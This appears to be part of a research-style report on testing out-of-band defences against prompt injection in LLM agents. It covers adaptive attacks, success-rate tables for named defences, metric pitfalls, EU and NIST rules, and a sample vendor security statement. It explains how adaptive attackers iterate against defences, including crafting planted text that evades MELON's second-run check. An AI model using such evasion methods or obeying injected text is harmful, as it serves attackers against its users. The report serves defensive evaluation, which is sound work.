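*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for designs such as CaMeL, which enforce rules outside the model. The attacker knows the policy and revises the hostile text after each failure. The attacker also tries to forge source labels, persuade people to approve bad actions, and find side channels (unintended ways for information to leak). According to the paper, it was not known in June 2026 whether these designs would withstand a strong attacker of this kind.

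### Adaptive testing

A fixed attack is a text that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack and revises it based on the result. Attackers can usually see what they are attacking, so an adaptive test is closer to the real threat.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reportedly kept attackers' success rates near zero. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes hostile texts, scores how well each one works on the defended model, and uses the best to improve its next proposals. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. Adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

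Wang, Xiang and colleagues later ran adaptive attacks on some of the same defences. The last column of the table comes from their personal-assistant tasks.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues | Adaptive attacks, *MetaPI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Spotlighting (markers separate trusted from untrusted text) | As low as 1% | Above 95% | 25% |
| Sandwiching (the user's request appears again after the untrusted text) | As low as 1% | Above 95% | 21% |
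| Meta-SecAlign (training on examples of attacks) | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| MELON (a second run checks the first) | Near zero | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design | 35% |

The MELON defence shows what an attacker gains by knowing a system's design. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, planted text probably caused them. An attacker who knows this can write text that takes effect only in the first run. No list of older attacks would contain such text, because nobody had a reason to write it before MELON existed.

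Developers also tend to build a defence around the attacks they know, sometimes by training a model on them. Testing the defence on similar attacks then shows little beyond how well it learned those examples.

The two adaptive columns differ widely because the models, tasks and effort differed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose whichever method seemed most likely to break each defence, while *MetaPI* allowed 12 rounds of revision. An adaptive test therefore gives only a minimum for what attackers can achieve. Some of the attackers in the 2025 study could also see a detector's confidence score, which an outsider emailing invoices normally could not.

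Other work has also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but by smaller margins. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive attack. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested ten defences on five models, also concludes that fixed tests often overestimate protection.

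Newer models are not exempt. *MetaPI*'s adaptive attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

### When a low rate means little

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to write the attacks, the success rate was only 29%, because the model often refused to write them. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, describes an adaptive attack that failed without ever receiving a useful signal about which texts were better. The paper does not count this failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claim to fixed attacks. Testers can check for such failures by running the same attacker against an undefended copy of the system. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended system is not evidence that the defence works.

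Even a defence that its own developers have tested adaptively may be weak. *AutoDojo* cites a 2020 study of image classifiers that broke 13 such defences. Developers may not try hard to break their own work, so a buyer should prefer tests by people who have something to gain from breaking it.

A system can also resist attacks by doing very little. In *MetaPI*'s command-line tasks, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed none of the ordinary tasks either. Meta-SecAlign, which scored 2% in the table, completed 23% of ordinary tasks and ran on a different model from the other defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations omit the false-alarm rate.

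These adaptive tests targeted single models or agents. ReMA, the attack on aggregation rules, is one of the few adaptive attacks designed for a group of agents. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that detectors such as G-Safeguard seem more effective than they are because the attackers used to test them wrote messages that were easy to distinguish from honest ones.

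### The operating record

A year of operation without a known loss is some evidence that a system is robust. Suppose 3,000 hostile invoices arrived during that year and none succeeded. If each had the same independent chance of success, that chance is probably below 0.1%, because if it were higher, the probability of at least one success would have been over 95%.

A company rarely knows how many attacks its system has received, and future attackers may use better methods. It may also have failed to notice an attack that succeeded. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists recent incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. One went undetected for 72 days, and in another the developer notified the victim after 84 days. Those agents were not under attack, but a careful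 attacker would presumably be at least as hard to notice.

The record is more useful for checking the assumptions behind a proof. If the company compares the bank's list of payments with the register every week, a single mismatch shows that the register check has failed or that somebody has bypassed it.

### What 44 evaluations measured

Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations, 42 of which keep the group's membership fixed. The other two let agents start new agents, within limits and under a single administrator. The 44 evaluations therefore provide almost no evidence about systems that strangers' agents can join.

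The audit also examined whether each work could show that interaction between agents mattered. A fair comparison with a single agent was possible for 21 works, but only six included one. In 36 works, at least some effects had no single-agent counterpart, and only twelve of these works compared different relations among the agents, such as who can message whom.

Only 18 of the 44 reported exactly how many agents took part. Without that number, a reader can't work out what share of the group was hostile, or whether the result fits a claimed fault bound.

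### Equal rates can hide different systems

Thirteen of the works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events as successes. One may count hostile messages that an agent accepts, while another may count whole runs that end in harm. Yang and colleagues warn that a rate of 60% in one benchmark can't be compared with 60% in another unless the definitions match.

Even when everyone uses the same definition, the rate doesn't show where the team stopped the attack. Suppose somebody sends 100 invoices with a false account number to each of two expenses teams. Neither team has a register check, but both have an officer who reviews payments before the money leaves.

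| Stage reached | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader passes on the false account number | 10 | 100 |
| Payment agent requests the payment | 10 | 80 |
| Money leaves | 10 | 10 |

If success means a lost payment, attacks succeed 10% of the time against each team. But Team A depends entirely on its mail reader, because the later stages stopped none of the ten attacks that reached them. An attacker who finds wording that always fools the mail reader could take all 100 payments. In Team B, the officer stops seven of every eight bad requests. Even if the attacker fooled both agents every time, about 12 or 13 payments would get through, provided the officer still stopped the same share. Team B's weakness is that every false account number gets past the mail reader and may end up in the shared claims record, where it could cause trouble later.

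The teams rank differently under another definition of a successful attack. *MetaPI* counts an attack as successful when an agent requests the harmful action, even if the action never takes place. By that measure, attacks would succeed 10% of the time against Team A and 80% of the time against Team B.

Yang and colleagues recommend that studies name the unit they count, define the event, and report how far attacks get. Twenty works recorded full traces of what the agents did, but only one mapped which events depended on which. Such a map doesn't prove cause, but a researcher can test for cause by replaying the run without the suspected message and seeing whether the harm disappears.

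### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its *Article 15*, reproduced on a European Commission page, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An ordinary team of AI agents that handles expenses would probably not count as high-risk.

The article uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors and faults, which is closer to reliability. It covers attackers under cybersecurity, requiring systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions interaction with other systems only in the paragraph about errors. The general duty to resist attackers could still cover a forged instruction passed between agents, but the article does not mention hostile members or how to count them.

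The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Delays in preparing technical standards were part of the reason. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), those standards will explain how providers can comply.

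Until they appear, nobody can test compliance against a common measure. Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics but not their robustness metrics. *Article 15*, a guide to the rule from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats how thorough robustness testing is and how strong cybersecurity is as matters for judgement in context rather than yes-or-no checks. Providers have good reason to want more precise criteria, because breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

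### Standards and official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which uses the US government's new term for AI, covers five proposed uses, including multi-agent systems. By late October 2026, NIST had released only an outline for predictive AI. An auditor could test many individual controls, such as whether an agent's access expires, but the multi-agent version does not yet exist.

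NIST's work on agent identity is further along. On 27 October 2026 it published ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Every agent should have its own identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet all ten, and a practical guide is due later. The project currently excludes external agents from untrusted sources (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*), and therefore some of the riskiest interactions.

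In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, they treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. So if a planted line made the expenses team pay a thief, the payment would not count as a control incident, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

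The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is also voluntary. It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. It directly covers interaction between agents, with entries for insecure communication and for failures that cascade from one agent to others. A tester could try to produce each failure, but the list sets no pass mark, so a vendor that claims to "address the OWASP Top 10" has not said how well its system does so.

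The Australian government's report by Reid and colleagues is entirely about interaction. It distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. The expenses team would move from the first group to the second if a supplier's billing agent joined under such rules, and the company could no longer fix every problem by itself. The report is a framework for analysis. It creates no obligations, makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to act. It lists the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

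### A specimen statement

None of these texts would give a buyer of the expenses team a claim to check, so the vendor has to write one. The example below uses invented figures and a version of the team with five policy checkers. It makes two separate claims because ordinary code can enforce the rule about accounts, while the policy decision depends on models.

The tolerance for policy decisions comes from a test of 60 simulated month-long campaigns, in which attackers succeeded three times, or 5%. With so few campaigns, the true success rate for attackers of the same skill could plausibly be as high as 12.4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so the tolerance in the statement is 13%.

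| | Payments | Policy decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Protected property | No payment goes to an account outside the register | Planted text does not turn a refusal into an approval |
| Attacker's powers | Knows the design, sends any email and controls any of the agents | Knows the design, sends up to 50 emails a month and controls one checker |
| Fault bound | Every agent may be hostile | One of the five checkers (f = 1, n = 5) |
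| Trusted parts | The payment software, the register, the officers who edit it and the bank | The same, plus the planner and the software that counts the votes |
| Tolerance | Zero | At most a 13% chance of any success in a month, against attackers as skilled as the testers |
| Support | Proof that every route to a payment includes the register check; no mismatch in weekly comparisons covering 14,000 payments | Independent testers who revised their attacks succeeded in 3 of 60 campaigns, and in 47 of 60 with the defences switched off |
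| Not covered | Wrong amounts paid to registered suppliers; an officer who registers a false account | False facts in a claim, such as inflated hours |

The statement applies to one release of the team, with a fixed list of models, prompts, tools, members and permissions. It does not cover data leaks or outages. It expires after six months, or sooner if anything on the list changes or a weekly comparison shows a mismatch.
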